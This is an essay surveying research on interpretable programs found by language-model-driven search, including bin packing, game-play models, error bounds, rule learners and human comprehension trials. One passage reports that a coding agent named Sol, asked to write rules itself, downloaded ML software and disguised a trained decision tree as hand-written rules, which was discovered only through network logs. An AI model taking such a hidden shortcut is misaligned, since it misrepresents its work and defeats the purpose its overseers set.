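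Sim and colleagues also used a standard tuning tool to look for better constants. Across all the datasets, this changed the programs' average results by 2.5% at most. Tuning made c12 worse on the kind of problem it was evolved for. With 1,000 items, its excess rose from 2.47% to 5.16%, slightly worse than best fit. The tool had to set ten thresholds using only five small sets of items. Herrmann and Pallez had only two thresholds to set, because they had worked out which numbers mattered, and they averaged over 100 problems for each combination.

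Their rule did better than the evolved programs and the standard methods on every distribution they tried. The comparison gave their rule an advantage, because they chose new values of a and b for each distribution but left c12 and c14 unchanged. They accept that their rule would be just as specialised with fixed thresholds. They also tried only uniform and Weibull distributions, and their rule shares c12's weakness when there are few items. The idea of avoiding gaps that later items are unlikely to fill carries over to new problems, along with an easy way to adjust it.

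### What people learned by reading the programs

Romera-Paredes and colleagues had already published the main idea behind the two thresholds. They observed that several of FunSearch's programs put an item in the fullest bin only if the fit is very tight and otherwise leave more space, which avoids small gaps that are unlikely ever to be filled. In their supplement, they add that best fit can leave gaps of 18 or 19 when the smallest item is 20. They didn't work out which parts of c12 mattered or try a simpler rule.

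They also proposed the procedure that Herrmann and Pallez later followed, in which FunSearch produces a program and researchers examine it for features they can use. Herrmann and Pallez say their study seems to support this procedure, but they object to calling the bin-packing result a mathematical discovery. They found no earlier research on these two distributions, so FunSearch may have beaten best fit on a problem that nobody had seriously tried to solve.

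The procedure had a clearer success in pure mathematics. A cap set is a collection of points, with coordinates of 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points lie on a line. Mathematicians want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow as the number of coordinates increases. They can prove a lower bound on the growth rate by building a related object called an admissible set. FunSearch wrote a program that built an admissible set raising the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

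The researchers wanted to understand this program, so they ran FunSearch on it again with a score intended to favour programs that were easier to interpret. The new version was more than twice as long, but it was easier to see that it handled the twelve coordinates in four groups of three. They checked the admissible set and found a matching symmetry. They then searched only for sets with that symmetry, which raised the lower bound to 2.2202, still well below the best known upper bound of 2.756. The longer program was easier to learn from, so length may be a poor measure of how hard a program is to understand.

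The claim that FunSearch's programs tend to be interpretable therefore holds for only some of them. Careful reading was enough to understand c12 and was useful for the admissible sets, but it failed for c14. These programs all date from 2023, and newer language models may write clearer ones, but a search that scores programs only by how few bins they use would still keep a line like the last one in c14 if it saved bins.

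As with Claude's attention programs, the finished code doesn't show where c14's last line came from. A log of the search could show when the line first appeared, but not why Codey wrote it.

### Programs as hypotheses about players

Researchers can also use this kind of search to explain behaviour, in which case the programs are again surrogates. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, to model how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors. In their data, 411 people had each played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots with patterns an attentive opponent could exploit. Four language models then played the same bots, and three of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1, won more often than people did.

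For each kind of player, AlphaEvolve looked for a program that predicts the player's next move from the game so far. It had two objectives, which were to predict well and to keep the program simple. The measure of simplicity was Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that estimates how hard code is to understand:

```
effort = (n1 / 2) * (N2 / n2) * (N1 + N2) * log2(n1 + n2)
```

N1 is the number of operators in the program, and N2 is the number of names and constants. n1 and n2 count only the different ones. The first lender's rule, `income - 600 * missed_payments < 1800`, has three operators and four names and constants, all different, so its effort is 1.5 × 7 × log2(7), or about 29. Shorter code can have a higher effort. If keywords count as operators, c14 has roughly half as many symbols as c12 but about twice the effort, which agrees with Herrmann and Pallez's experience.

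Wang and colleagues started with the programs that no other program beat on both objectives. They kept those whose predictions on games held back from the search scored within 0.005 of the best program's, then chose the simplest. On this scale, random guessing scores 0.333, and the program for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. Their selection rule would have cut c12's five useless branches, since removing them makes the program simpler without changing its choices.

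All the chosen programs learn which moves have worked well and keep a record of the opponent's habits. They differ in how detailed that record is.

| Player | What the program records about the opponent | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|
| People | how often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often the opponent plays each move | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | how often each move follows the opponent's previous move | 9 |
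| GPT 5.1 | how often each move follows the opponent's previous two moves | 27 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the three stronger models win more often than people because they keep a more detailed picture of their opponents. They state that the programs are hypotheses supported by how well they predict, and do not claim to have found how the players actually decide. Their claim is more modest and better supported than the one Penkov and Ramamoorthy made about their Pong network.

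Part of that evidence comes from using one player's program to predict another player's moves. The program for people predicted the language models' moves less well than the models' own programs did, and the models' programs predicted people's moves less well than the program for people did, even after the researchers refitted the programs' adjustable numbers. The programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's moves nearly as well as their own. The difference between people and these models is therefore better supported than the difference between storing 9 numbers and storing 27.

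The researchers also checked whether the chosen programs were unusual. Most of the well-fitting programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro kept some record of the opponent, and nearly all learned from past rewards. However, the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote all the programs, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The researchers had prompted it to act as an expert in behavioural game theory and write models of human behaviour, so it may have repeatedly used ideas common in that field.

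The program for people also describes an average, since the researchers fitted one set of numbers to everybody. A three-number record could be the simplest good fit to the whole group even if some people noticed which move tended to follow which and others noticed nothing.

Researchers could test the hypothesis more directly in the language models. Wang and colleagues propose using mechanistic interpretability to check whether a model's internal computation contains anything like these records. GPT OSS 120B would be the easiest to examine because its weights are public, but its program has one of the two least detailed records.

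## A program learner that records its search

A log of FunSearch's search could show when the last line of c14 appeared, but not why. In *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs*, Singhal, Mishra and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim for their own method, LLM-PV. They write that it makes both the program and the learning process transparent, because each run returns readable code and a record of the candidates and their errors.

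### Proposing, running and selecting programs

The letters PV stand for "propose and verify". LLM-PV starts with labelled examples, each an input with a yes-or-no answer, and divides them into a training half and a validation half. It then takes four steps:

1. It shows a language model the training examples and asks for a concise Python function that reproduces the answers.
2. The language model writes up to five candidates in separate attempts.
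3. LLM-PV discards duplicates and programs that fail to run, and tries the rest on the validation examples.
4. It returns the program with the fewest validation errors.

Unlike FunSearch, LLM-PV sends no scores back to its language model, so the validation examples play no part in writing the candidates.

Singhal and colleagues supplied 200 labelled examples per task and tested the chosen program on 10,000 new inputs. They generated the answers from known rules. If the answers came from a lender's model instead, the same procedure would return a surrogate for that model, with an error rate equal to one minus its fidelity.

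### Results on thirteen tasks

Most inputs were strings of 100 bits or digits, and guessing would score 50%. In the ten-bit parity task, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in ten hidden positions is odd. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose the positions. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so fifty examples would usually leave only the right one. Finding it is still hard because a program that uses nine of the ten positions does no better than guessing.

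The table gives test accuracy on seven of the thirteen tasks. For the trained networks, it shows the best of three language models with one to two billion parameters.

| Task | Trained from scratch | Pretrained, then fine-tuned | LLM-PV, GPT-5 without tools | LLM-PV, GPT-5 with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-bit parity | 51.3% | 50.7% | 50.4% | 100% |
| Balanced brackets | 51.5% | 52.7% | 79.9% | 100% |
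| Is the number prime? | 58.8% | 58.9% | 52.9% | 100% |
| Is the number plus 47 prime? | 56.0% | 60.3% | 64.0% | 80.6% |
| Does a graph have many separate parts? | 54.7% | 65.7% | 51.0% | 96.9% |
| Does a string contain a fixed pattern? | 51.5% | 61.5% | 78.4% | 100% |
| Parity of a cryptographic hash | 51.0% | 51.2% | 50.2% | 50.1% |

When GPT-5 could run code while working on a candidate, LLM-PV scored 100% on ten of the thirteen tasks. The networks did not generalize even with more data. One trained from scratch on 100,000 examples of ten-bit parity fit nearly all of them but scored 50.7% on new inputs.

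The comparison shows that LLM-PV works on these tasks, but not that it learns more from 200 examples alone than the networks do. GPT-5 is much more capable than the small networks and had already been trained on a lot of material about algorithms. However, Singhal and colleagues chose the fine-tuned networks' settings by test accuracy, which favoured those networks.

### The search for a primality test

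The main example of a transparent search is a trace in which GPT-5 works out a rule for 100-digit numbers from 100 labelled examples. All the numbers end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so none can be identified as non-prime from its last digit. GPT-5 first tries rules based on whether the numbers are odd or even and on their digit sums, but neither works. It then tries remainders after division, which predict most of the labels. Finally, it tries Miller–Rabin, a standard fast test for primes, which matches every label.

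A reader of this trace learns which simpler rules failed and can rerun each of them. The record is even better in another trace, for ten-bit parity, where GPT-5 treated the examples as a system of linear equations and solved it. Anyone could repeat this calculation, and it fully accounts for the ten positions in the program.

The last step of the primality trace has no such calculation behind it. Remainders suggest that divisibility matters, but nobody could derive Miller–Rabin from 100 answers. GPT-5 must have learned the algorithm earlier, presumably from textbooks and code in its pretraining data, the text OpenAI first trained it on. The log doesn't show which sources these were. GPT-5 may even have started with primality as its main hypothesis, since long numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9 are a strong hint, and tried the simpler rules only for the sake of order.

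The evidence also comes from two kinds of record. One is the log that LLM-PV can keep of each candidate's code and validation errors, which outsiders can check by running the code. The other is the trace, which is the language model's own account of its work. Singhal and colleagues obtained the primality trace from ChatGPT's website, whereas for LLM-PV they prompted the model to output only code. The trace therefore illustrates how GPT-5 can search, but it doesn't document the runs behind the accuracy figures.

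In the task with 47 added, the correct program is only one addition longer than an ordinary primality test, yet accuracy fell from 100% to 80.6%. With five other wordings of the prompt, it ranged from 77.9% to 86.7%. Singhal and colleagues interpret these scores as a sign that LLM-PV often finds a transferable structure, but the exact rule would score 100%. LLM-PV's success therefore seems to depend on how familiar a rule is from pretraining, as well as how short it is.

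### How length limits the error

Fitting the training examples is weak evidence by itself that a program will work on new inputs. When Singhal and colleagues gave LLM-PV only ten examples of ten-bit parity, it returned a program that matched its training examples perfectly but scored 49.3% on new inputs. A perfect fit deserves less trust when many other programs could have achieved it by luck.

Suppose a program is wrong on a share ε of all inputs. The chance that it gets m random examples right is (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). With N candidates, the chance that at least one program this bad passes is at most N times as large. Setting that chance to δ gives a limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

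```
error <= (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / m
```

If the program could be any string of L characters from an alphabet of |Σ| symbols, N is |Σ|^L. The paper's bound adds a small term because nobody knows the length in advance:

```
error <= (L * ln|Σ| + ln(2L²/δ)) / m
```

For 200 examples, 128 symbols and 95% confidence, m is 200 and δ is 0.05. A program of 20 characters with no errors on the examples has this limit:

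```
(20 * 4.852 + ln(16,000)) / 200 = (97.0 + 9.7) / 200 = 0.53
```

Guessing is wrong half the time on a task with two equally common answers, so even this limit is useless. At 100 characters the formula gives 2.49. No error rate can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for any program of 39 characters or more.

The bound also penalises readable names. The first lender's rule has 12 characters and a limit of 0.33 when written as `i-600*m<1800`. Written as `income-600*missed_payments<1800`, it makes the same decisions but has 31 characters and a limit of 0.80. The bound becomes useful with more data. For a compact ten-bit parity program, Singhal and colleagues calculate that 10,000 examples would guarantee an accuracy of about 95%, even at a much stricter confidence level.

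### How many candidates someone tried

The limit is much tighter on fresh examples, which nobody used to write the candidates, because N is then the number of programs scored on those examples rather than the number that could exist. The table applies the first formula to a program with no errors on 200 fresh examples, again with 95% confidence.

| Candidates scored on the same 200 examples | Limit on the error |
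|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.050 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.084 |

If the program were a surrogate for a lender's model, its fidelity would be at least 98.5% in the first row and at least 91.6% in the last. The program could be identical in both rows, so a reader needs the search log to know which minimum applies.

These limits rest on several assumptions:

- The examples are independent random draws from the same population as future inputs, with correct answers.
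- Someone fixed the whole list of candidates before seeing how any of them did on the examples.
- The chosen program made no errors on them.

Singhal and colleagues also assume that some program in the class is exactly right, although the argument for a program with no errors doesn't depend on this assumption. The error is an average over the population, so a program could meet the error limit and still be wrong about every member of a small group.

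LLM-PV satisfies the second condition by keeping its validation examples out of the prompt. GPT-5 may try hundreds of ideas on the training examples while writing a candidate, but those trials don't raise the limit because only the five finished programs count. With 100 validation examples and no errors, the limit is (ln 5 + ln 20) / 100, or 0.046.

None of this ensures that a good program is among the five. For 97.5% confidence that at least one is good enough, each attempt must have about a 52% chance of success, because 0.48^5 is about 0.025. That chance depends on the language model and its pretraining, and five logged attempts give only a rough estimate of it. A user can trust a program that passes validation without knowing this chance, but would need to know it to predict whether LLM-PV will work on the next task.

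### Other facts about the search that affect trust

A log supports these calculations only if it is complete. An analyst could run LLM-PV a thousand times on the same validation examples and publish only the best run. The published log would then show five candidates, although the analyst had tested 5,000. Trying several prompts and reporting only the best one has the same effect on a smaller scale.

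If the language model revises its programs using validation scores, the candidates are no longer fixed in advance, so counting them isn't enough to bound the error. Testing the final program on examples that played no part in the search solves this problem. If it gets all 10,000 fresh test inputs right, its error is at most 0.03%, with 95% confidence, however many candidates came before it.

The rejected programs can also help explain why the chosen program does worse on new data. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes choosing a program on 60 examples, then comparing its drop in performance on held-out data with that of the whole pool. The chosen program dropped about as much as the others, which suggests that the new examples were harder, not that the program had been chosen by luck. This comparison requires the rejected programs as well as the chosen one. However,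 the held-out examples came from a different distribution, so the limits above would not apply to them.

A reader also needs to know what the search rewarded, since a search can favour misleading programs. Each of these facts could change a reader's confidence in a program, even though the program itself stays the same. Knowing why GPT-5 proposed Miller–Rabin would not change the result of a fresh test, though it might help explain a failure.

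### Rule sets from coding models

LLM-PV returns one program from a few attempts. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, instead build a classifier one rule at a time. In each round, their system, CLIPPER, gives a language model up to 100 examples and asks for one rule. It scores the rule on all the training data, keeps or rejects it, and gives more weight to examples that the current rules handle badly. The finished classifier labels a new case by adding up the weights of the rules that apply, without using the language model.

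A user can inspect the rules, their weights and the queries that the language model made while writing them. The median number of rules per set ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across the main settings, although some sets had far more. On the Adult census data, the first rule in one run predicted a high income for married people aged 30 or over who had at least 13 years of education and worked at least 40 hours a week.

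The queries behind this rule partly explain why the language model chose it. Adding the age condition cut the weight of wrongly covered examples from 0.021 to 0.016 and left the weight of correctly covered ones at 0.141. But the language model had also tested a rule based on large capital gains, which covered a weight of 0.100 correctly and none wrongly. CLIPPER's own measure is the square root of the correctly covered weight minus the square root of the wrongly covered weight, which gives 0.32 for the rejected rule and 0.25 for the chosen one. The language model may have preferred the rule with wider coverage because the prompt asked for a large group, but the queries don't show whether that was the reason.

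Kumar and colleagues also tested the influence of background knowledge, which no log could show. They replaced every meaningful name in eight datasets with an arbitrary label, such as "a01" for "age". Average error rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. On COMPAS it rose from 33.5% to 36.0%, which suggests that the language model had used assumptions about what the names meant as well as patterns in the examples, though the experiment does not identify those assumptions.

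Sometimes a log shows that a program was produced differently than it appears. The researchers asked general-purpose coding agents to write short if-then rules by examining the data. In 10 of 24 runs, an agent called Sol downloaded machine-learning software. In one of these runs, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's splits into if-then rules. The finished code didn't show this, and the researchers found out from records of the agent's network access. When they prohibited the shortcut, Sol's average error on seven datasets rose from 20.7% to 22.9%.

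Kumar and colleagues conclude that "readable rules alone do not reveal how they were found". The shortcut made Sol's rules more accurate, so someone who only wanted good predictions might have welcomed it. But it spoiled the experiment, which was meant to measure how well the agents could write rules themselves.

### Thousands of lines of readable features

Programs that process complex inputs such as images may be too long for anyone to read. *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (Poesia and Sampaio, 2025) presents LeaPR, a method that combines code with decision trees. A language model writes functions that each turn an input into one number, called a feature. A random forest of 500 decision trees then combines up to 1,000 features to make a prediction.

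Each feature comes with a short description. One feature counts the loose ends of the lines in a handwritten digit, because an 8 usually has none and a 5 has two. The language model wrote this feature when one version of LeaPR needed to separate 8s from 5s, so its original purpose is clear from the search. But LeaPR later trains a new forest on all the features, and that forest may use this one for something else.

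A single feature can be easy to follow, but one chess model used up to 50,000 lines of feature code, too many for anyone to simulate by hand. Poesia and Sampaio therefore used SHAP to find the features that mattered most. In a model that distinguishes human from AI-written text, two of the top three features measured the share of curly quotation marks and the share of text in parentheses. Its F1 score of 98.8 was close to a specialised detector's 99.0. From these features, though, a reader can see that the model relied partly on typography, which a writer could easily change.

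The same approach exposed a mistake in a model that classifies birds as land birds or water birds. The model recognised every land bird in the validation images with a land background, but only 84% of those with a water background. For one misclassified bird, two of the three most important features tested for vegetation. The descriptions made the problem easy to spot but did not make the whole forest understandable. The explanation also depends on SHAP having picked the right features.

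### A map of the search

A long search can also produce more records than people can use. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a visual interface for searches in which a language model repeatedly modifies programs. The interface displays the programs as a tree, with lines connecting each program to its modified versions and colours showing scores. A user can open any program to see its code, its test results and a description of the intended change, or compare two programs side by side. A chat assistant explains the code.

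Users can also intervene by suggesting a change, merging two programs or banning one from having further descendants. One of the paper's co-authors used the system for about 16 hours over a week on a network-routing problem. He noticed that the best program ran for at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed, and suggested that it keep searching until just before the limit. The score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. Someone reading only the final code could see that the program uses nearly all the allowed time, but not that a person had suggested this.

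In a study with 12 participants, Liang and colleagues compared EvoMaestro with the interface of an existing system. On average, participants rated how well they could understand the search at 6.2 out of 7 with EvoMaestro and 4.7 with the other interface. They also reported a lower mental workload with EvoMaestro. These ratings don't measure whether participants understood the programs correctly, and the trees in the study had only 50 programs. The researchers warn that the generated descriptions and chat answers may be plausible but wrong, and that users may miss such errors outside their own field.

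## Experiments on what people understand from machine-learned rules

The EvoMaestro study relied on people's own ratings, but several studies since 2016 have tested understanding directly by showing people a machine-learned program and then asking them about new cases. Participants in these tests saw the finished rules but not the search that produced them, so the results also indicate how much people can gain from reading the rules when the learning process is hidden.

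### Learning the grandfather relation

Most of these studies use inductive logic programming (ILP), a form of program induction in which the programs consist of logical rules. The inducer receives background facts, such as who is whose father or mother. It also receives positive examples, which the rules must cover, and negative examples, which they must not. For the relation "grandfather", it might return this program:

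```
grandfather(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), father(Z,Y).
grandfather(X,Y) :- father(X,Z), mother(Z,Y).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma between conditions means "and". The top line covers a father's father, and the bottom line covers a mother's father.

Muggleton and colleagues used Metagol, an ILP system that builds rules from templates. One template is "P holds between x and y if Q holds between x and z, and R holds between z and y". Metagol looks for relations to replace Q and R. With only "father" and "mother" available, there are four combinations. If John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother, the positive example grandfather(john, harry) requires "father" followed by "mother". An example of a father's father requires "father" twice. Negative examples involving grandmothers rule out the other two combinations.

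Metagol can also invent a relation. Defining "great-grandparent" with only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules, one for each possible line of descent. With an invented relation that means "parent", it takes three. But Metagol has no information about what people call this relation, so the program contains a label such as p1.

In 1988 the machine-learning pioneer Donald Michie proposed three criteria for learning systems:

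- **Weak:** the system's predictions improve with more data.
- **Strong:** its output is also symbolic, like the two rules above.
- **Ultra-strong:** people who study the output also perform better than people who study only the data.

A neural network can meet the weak criterion, and an inducer that returns a program can meet the strong one. Only a test with people can show whether a system meets the ultra-strong criterion, and Muggleton and colleagues found no record of such a test before their own.

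### Four family relations

Their first experiment examined what makes a logic program easier to understand. They analysed answers from 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück, who had all taken a course in Prolog, the language of the programs. The students studied programs for "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", with the target relation always labelled p. For each program, they answered five questions about whether the relation held between two given people and two about who would satisfy it.

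Programs with meaningful names, such as "mother", were easier to understand than programs with arbitrary ones, such as "q2". Students who could say what the invented relation p meant also answered more questions correctly, but making them name it before the questions didn't help. Including p in the program didn't help in general either. It brought a marginally significant gain for "great-grandparent", where it shortens the program most, but only when the other names were arbitrary and students named p after the questions.

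Students scored lowest on the "ancestor" program even though it is short. Its definition refers to itself, because an ancestor is either a parent or a parent of an ancestor. Thirty-two of the 78 students identified the relation correctly.

Under the researchers' definition of comprehensibility, people answer questions without seeing the program. The experiment departed slightly from this by showing the program again on the page with the first question, so the scores may reflect careful reading more than memory.

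### A rule that students could use but not find

To test the ultra-strong criterion, Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as a chemistry problem, replacing the family tree with invented chemical observations and the word "grandparent" with "exothermic". Metagol learned four rules from a small set of positive and negative examples.

The 43 participants were students with a good background in Prolog and logic. The researchers gave 22 of them the examples, asked them to work out the rules and tested them with seven questions. They then showed these students Metagol's rules and gave them an equivalent test. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, saw Metagol's rules and took one test.

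Only one of the 22 students found the correct rules. The researchers left this student out of the averages.

| Group | Test | Mean score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to find the rules | before seeing them | 1.76 |
| Tried to find the rules | after seeing them | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules without trying to find them | after seeing them | 4.33 |

The average score in the group that tried to find the rules rose from 25% to 75%. Some of this gain could come from practice, since these students had already worked on the problem and taken a similar test. The other group averaged 62% without that practice. This is 37 percentage points above the first group's unaided 25%, which gives a more cautious estimate of the benefit.

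However, the unaided score may be somewhat too low. Random guessing on the five yes-or-no questions would have earned 2.5 points on average, more than these students got. Many of them presumably answered "don't know", as some students did in the first experiment, so the score may partly reflect reluctance to guess. With the rules, both groups still scored much higher than 2.5.

The students didn't see which rules Metagol had tried and rejected, and most could still use the ones it returned. This is good evidence that people can understand a program without knowing how a machine found it, if understanding means being able to apply it to new cases. The evidence is limited to four short rules and readers who knew the language. The test also didn't measure whether the students could tell if Metagol had learned the right rules, because they would have needed the examples as well as the rules to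 judge that.

### Explanations that made players worse

A learned rule can also leave people worse off than they would have been without it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the explanatory effect of a rule as a difference in accuracy on new cases:

```
explanatory effect = accuracy after studying the examples with the rule
                     - accuracy after studying the examples alone
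```

The rule is beneficial if the effect is positive and harmful if it is negative. By the cautious estimate, the chemistry rules had an effect of 0.62 − 0.25 = +0.37.

Ai and colleagues looked for effects in a game with the same structure as noughts and crosses. In the Island Game, two players take turns claiming nine territories spread over three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The researchers disguised the game because trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had shown no consistent effect. They thought this was partly because adults already know how to play.

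The ILP system MIPlain learned rules for positions that a player can win in one, two or three moves. The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed results from 58 who had middling scores on a first test of 15 positions. In training, all 58 repeatedly chose between two moves and then learned which was correct. Half of them also saw explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers had produced from MIPlain's rules. Everyone then took a second test with rotated and flipped versions of the original positions.

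| Moves needed to win | Effect of the explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One | none detected | not significant |
| Two | beneficial | 0.028 |
| Three | harmful | 0.005 |

A separate group of 30 people also explained six of their moves in writing, and those moves give a rough estimate of the effect for two-move positions. People who had seen MIPlain's explanations chose correctly in 19 of 37 cases, and the others in 14 of 33, so the effect is 0.51 − 0.42 = +0.09. Both accuracies are probably lower than on the whole test, because the researchers preferred to ask about moves that were wrong or slow.

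The evidence for harm is stronger than the evidence for benefit. A simple correction for testing three kinds of position lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and only the harmful effect remains significant. A small student sample showed no significant effect, but only two of the students had learned without explanations.

### Why a correct rule can be too much

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a theory they call the cognitive window, in which a rule helps people only if they can learn it and applying it takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. MIPlain's rule for winning in one move saves no effort, because a player can simply look for a winning move. Its rule for winning in three moves is too complex to learn in a short session.

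The theory measures how hard a rule set is to learn by the number of programs that a learner might have to consider:

```
number of programs = m^n * p^((1 + j) * n)
```

Here m is the number of templates, n is the number of rules in the program, p is the number of available relations and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. For the Island Game, m is 4, p is 2 and j is 2, so each additional rule multiplies the total by 4 × 2³ = 32.

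| Rules in the program | Possible programs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 1,048,576 |
| 7 | about 34 billion |

Ai and colleagues estimated from the written answers that the online participants could take in programs of up to two rules and the students up to four. The three-move strategy has seven rules when written out in full. A player who remembers only some of them may do worse than if they had relied on ordinary judgement. This explanation is plausible, but the limits of two and four come from the same experiment that showed the harm, so the theory fits these results but did not predict them.

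The harmful rules expressed a sound strategy that MIPlain had learned, and the explanations described it accurately. Measuring fidelity or faithfulness would therefore not have revealed the problem.

### Teaching merging before sorting

People may also understand a program better if they learn its parts in a suitable order. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) tested this with two tasks in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*. In one, participants merged two rows of fruit, each already ordered by weight, into a single ordered row. In the other, they sorted a jumbled row. They couldn't see the weights and had to compare fruits two at a time on a balance scale.

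Merging is the main step in merge sort, an efficient sorting method. A version of Metagol needed five rules to define sorting from basic actions, but only three if it had already learned merging. The researchers expected that learning merging first would also help people.

The analysis covered 79 of the 124 people recruited, those whose scores on a reasoning test were within one standard deviation of the average. About half had learned merging first and half sorting first. In each group, about half had also seen explanations based on Metagol's rules for merging. Those who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). The explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores.

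Forgetting may also partly explain why participants who learned sorting first did worse. Everyone took the sorting test last, so these participants had a lesson on merging between their sorting lesson and the test.

Ai and colleagues also compared the order in which participants weighed fruits with the steps of known sorting algorithms. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, the share of attempts resembling merge sort rose from 2.5% in training to 10% in the test, or 16 of 160 attempts. With explanations, that share reached only 2.5%. However, the share resembling quick sort, which also divides a row into smaller groups, rose from 17.5% to 23.8%. The researchers see signs that novices rediscovered divide-and-conquer methods. But the numbers are small, and between a fifth and a third of all test attempts matched no known algorithm.

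### Programs that choose actions

These trials needed dozens of people to test a few rules, which makes the method expensive for anyone who induces programs in large numbers. Researchers have therefore proposed automatic substitutes, mainly for programmatic policies. A policy is a procedure that chooses an action in each situation, and a programmatic policy takes the form of a program instead of a neural network. The following one, from Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *Scheduling That Speaks*, decides which job a factory should process next:

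```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the most work remaining
else if -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    choose the job with the fewest operations remaining
else:
    choose the job with the shortest processing time
```

The abbreviations stand for measures of the factory's current state. For example, AM is the share of machines available, and ST describes the balance of the shortest remaining operation times. Suppose all five measures equal 0.5. The sum on the top line is then 0.235, so the program chooses the job with the most work remaining. If ST rises to 0.7, that sum falls to −0.133 and the other sum is 0.307, so the program switches to the job with the fewest operations remaining.

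Factories already use all three of these scheduling rules, and anyone can check the arithmetic. But the weights don't show why a change in ST should nearly reverse the priorities. Hu and colleagues call their programs human-understandable. The contributions they list include tests of schedule quality and the amount of computation needed, but no test of whether factory staff can predict what a program will do.

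### Rebuilding a program from its description

Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, note that researchers commonly present a few programs and simply claim that they are interpretable. Their alternative, the LINT score, uses language models in place of human readers:

1. One model, the explainer, describes the program in everyday language. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
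2. Another model checks the description for jargon. If it finds any, the explainer writes a new one.
3. A third model, the reconstructor, writes a program from the description.
4. The score measures how closely the new program's behaviour matches the original's.

The reconstructor makes five attempts, and the best one counts. The LINT score for a set of programs is the average of these best results, usually on a scale from 0 to 1.

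Bashir and colleagues tested the score with GPT-4 on ten ordinary C programs and on deliberately unreadable programs for the same tasks, all winners of a contest for obscure code. The ordinary programs all scored 1 and the unreadable ones all scored 0. The researchers then added lines to policies for a strategy game without changing how the policies played. The table gives the share of game situations in which the original and rebuilt policies chose the same actions.

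| Policies | Original | Some useless lines | More useless lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 written by a search algorithm | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| 10 written by people | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.85 |

A policy picked at random from the other 19 machine-written ones matched the original in 0.733 of situations. The rebuilt policies, which scored 0.732, were therefore no closer to the originals than randomly chosen ones, although their score looks fairly high on a scale from 0 to 1.

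These results show that GPT-4 had more trouble describing and rebuilding cluttered and obscure programs. They extend to people only if obscure code is a good stand-in for code that people fail to understand, which Bashir and colleagues assume. Bashir and colleagues also warn that a language model may know more about a strategy game than a beginner who hopes to learn from the policy, in which case LINT would overstate how understandable the policy is. LINT could understate this for a policy written in a language that the intended readers know well and the model doesn't.

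A high score also doesn't prove that the description conveyed everything in the program. In one example, the original policy trains worker units in the direction "up" and light units in the direction "left". The rebuilt policy contains the same directions, but the published description mentions neither, so the reconstructor must have guessed them or inferred them from something else in its prompt.

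The rebuilt policy also gives worker training a lower priority than the original does. The two policies still behaved identically in the test games, because the player could not yet afford the competing actions when the difference in priority would have mattered. Like fidelity, the score depends on which situations researchers test.

### Measuring time and size

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, use two measures related to Lipton's idea of simulatability. They use the time a computer takes to choose an action as a proxy for the effort a person would need to work out one decision, and the program's size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading all of it. They avoid language models, which they consider too slow for large experiments.

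These measurements would be meaningless if one policy used fast library functions and another used plain arithmetic. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy into simple Python that performs one operation after another. In one example, a call to a prediction function becomes three sums and a few comparisons. Without this step, policies of the same type got almost the same measurements even when some had many more parameters.

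The researchers trained about 40,000 small policies to imitate neural networks that could already perform control tasks or play video games. They found that decision trees were faster than small neural networks, but that the networks could be smaller than trees with a similar number of parameters. A tree can be larger yet faster because each decision uses only part of it. A complete tree with seven levels of yes-or-no tests contains 127 tests, but any one decision uses only seven, while a neural network typically performs all its arithmetic for every decision. A tree may therefore be easier than a network to check for a single decision but harder to review as a whole.

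Kohler and colleagues argue that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found trees easier to understand than equations. This support is limited because agreement about broad types of model doesn't show that the measures can rank two particular programs correctly.

The trials with people give reasons to doubt that measurements of a program can show how well people will understand it. Meaningful names helped the students in Osnabrück, but longer names count against a program when its size is measured. The "ancestor" program and c14, the bin-packing program that two scheduling experts struggled to understand, were both short but hard. The sorting lessons may have worked better in one order than the other, which no measurement of the finished program could reveal. LINT might register the effect of names, since a language model can use them, but it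 cannot account for what a particular reader learned beforehand.

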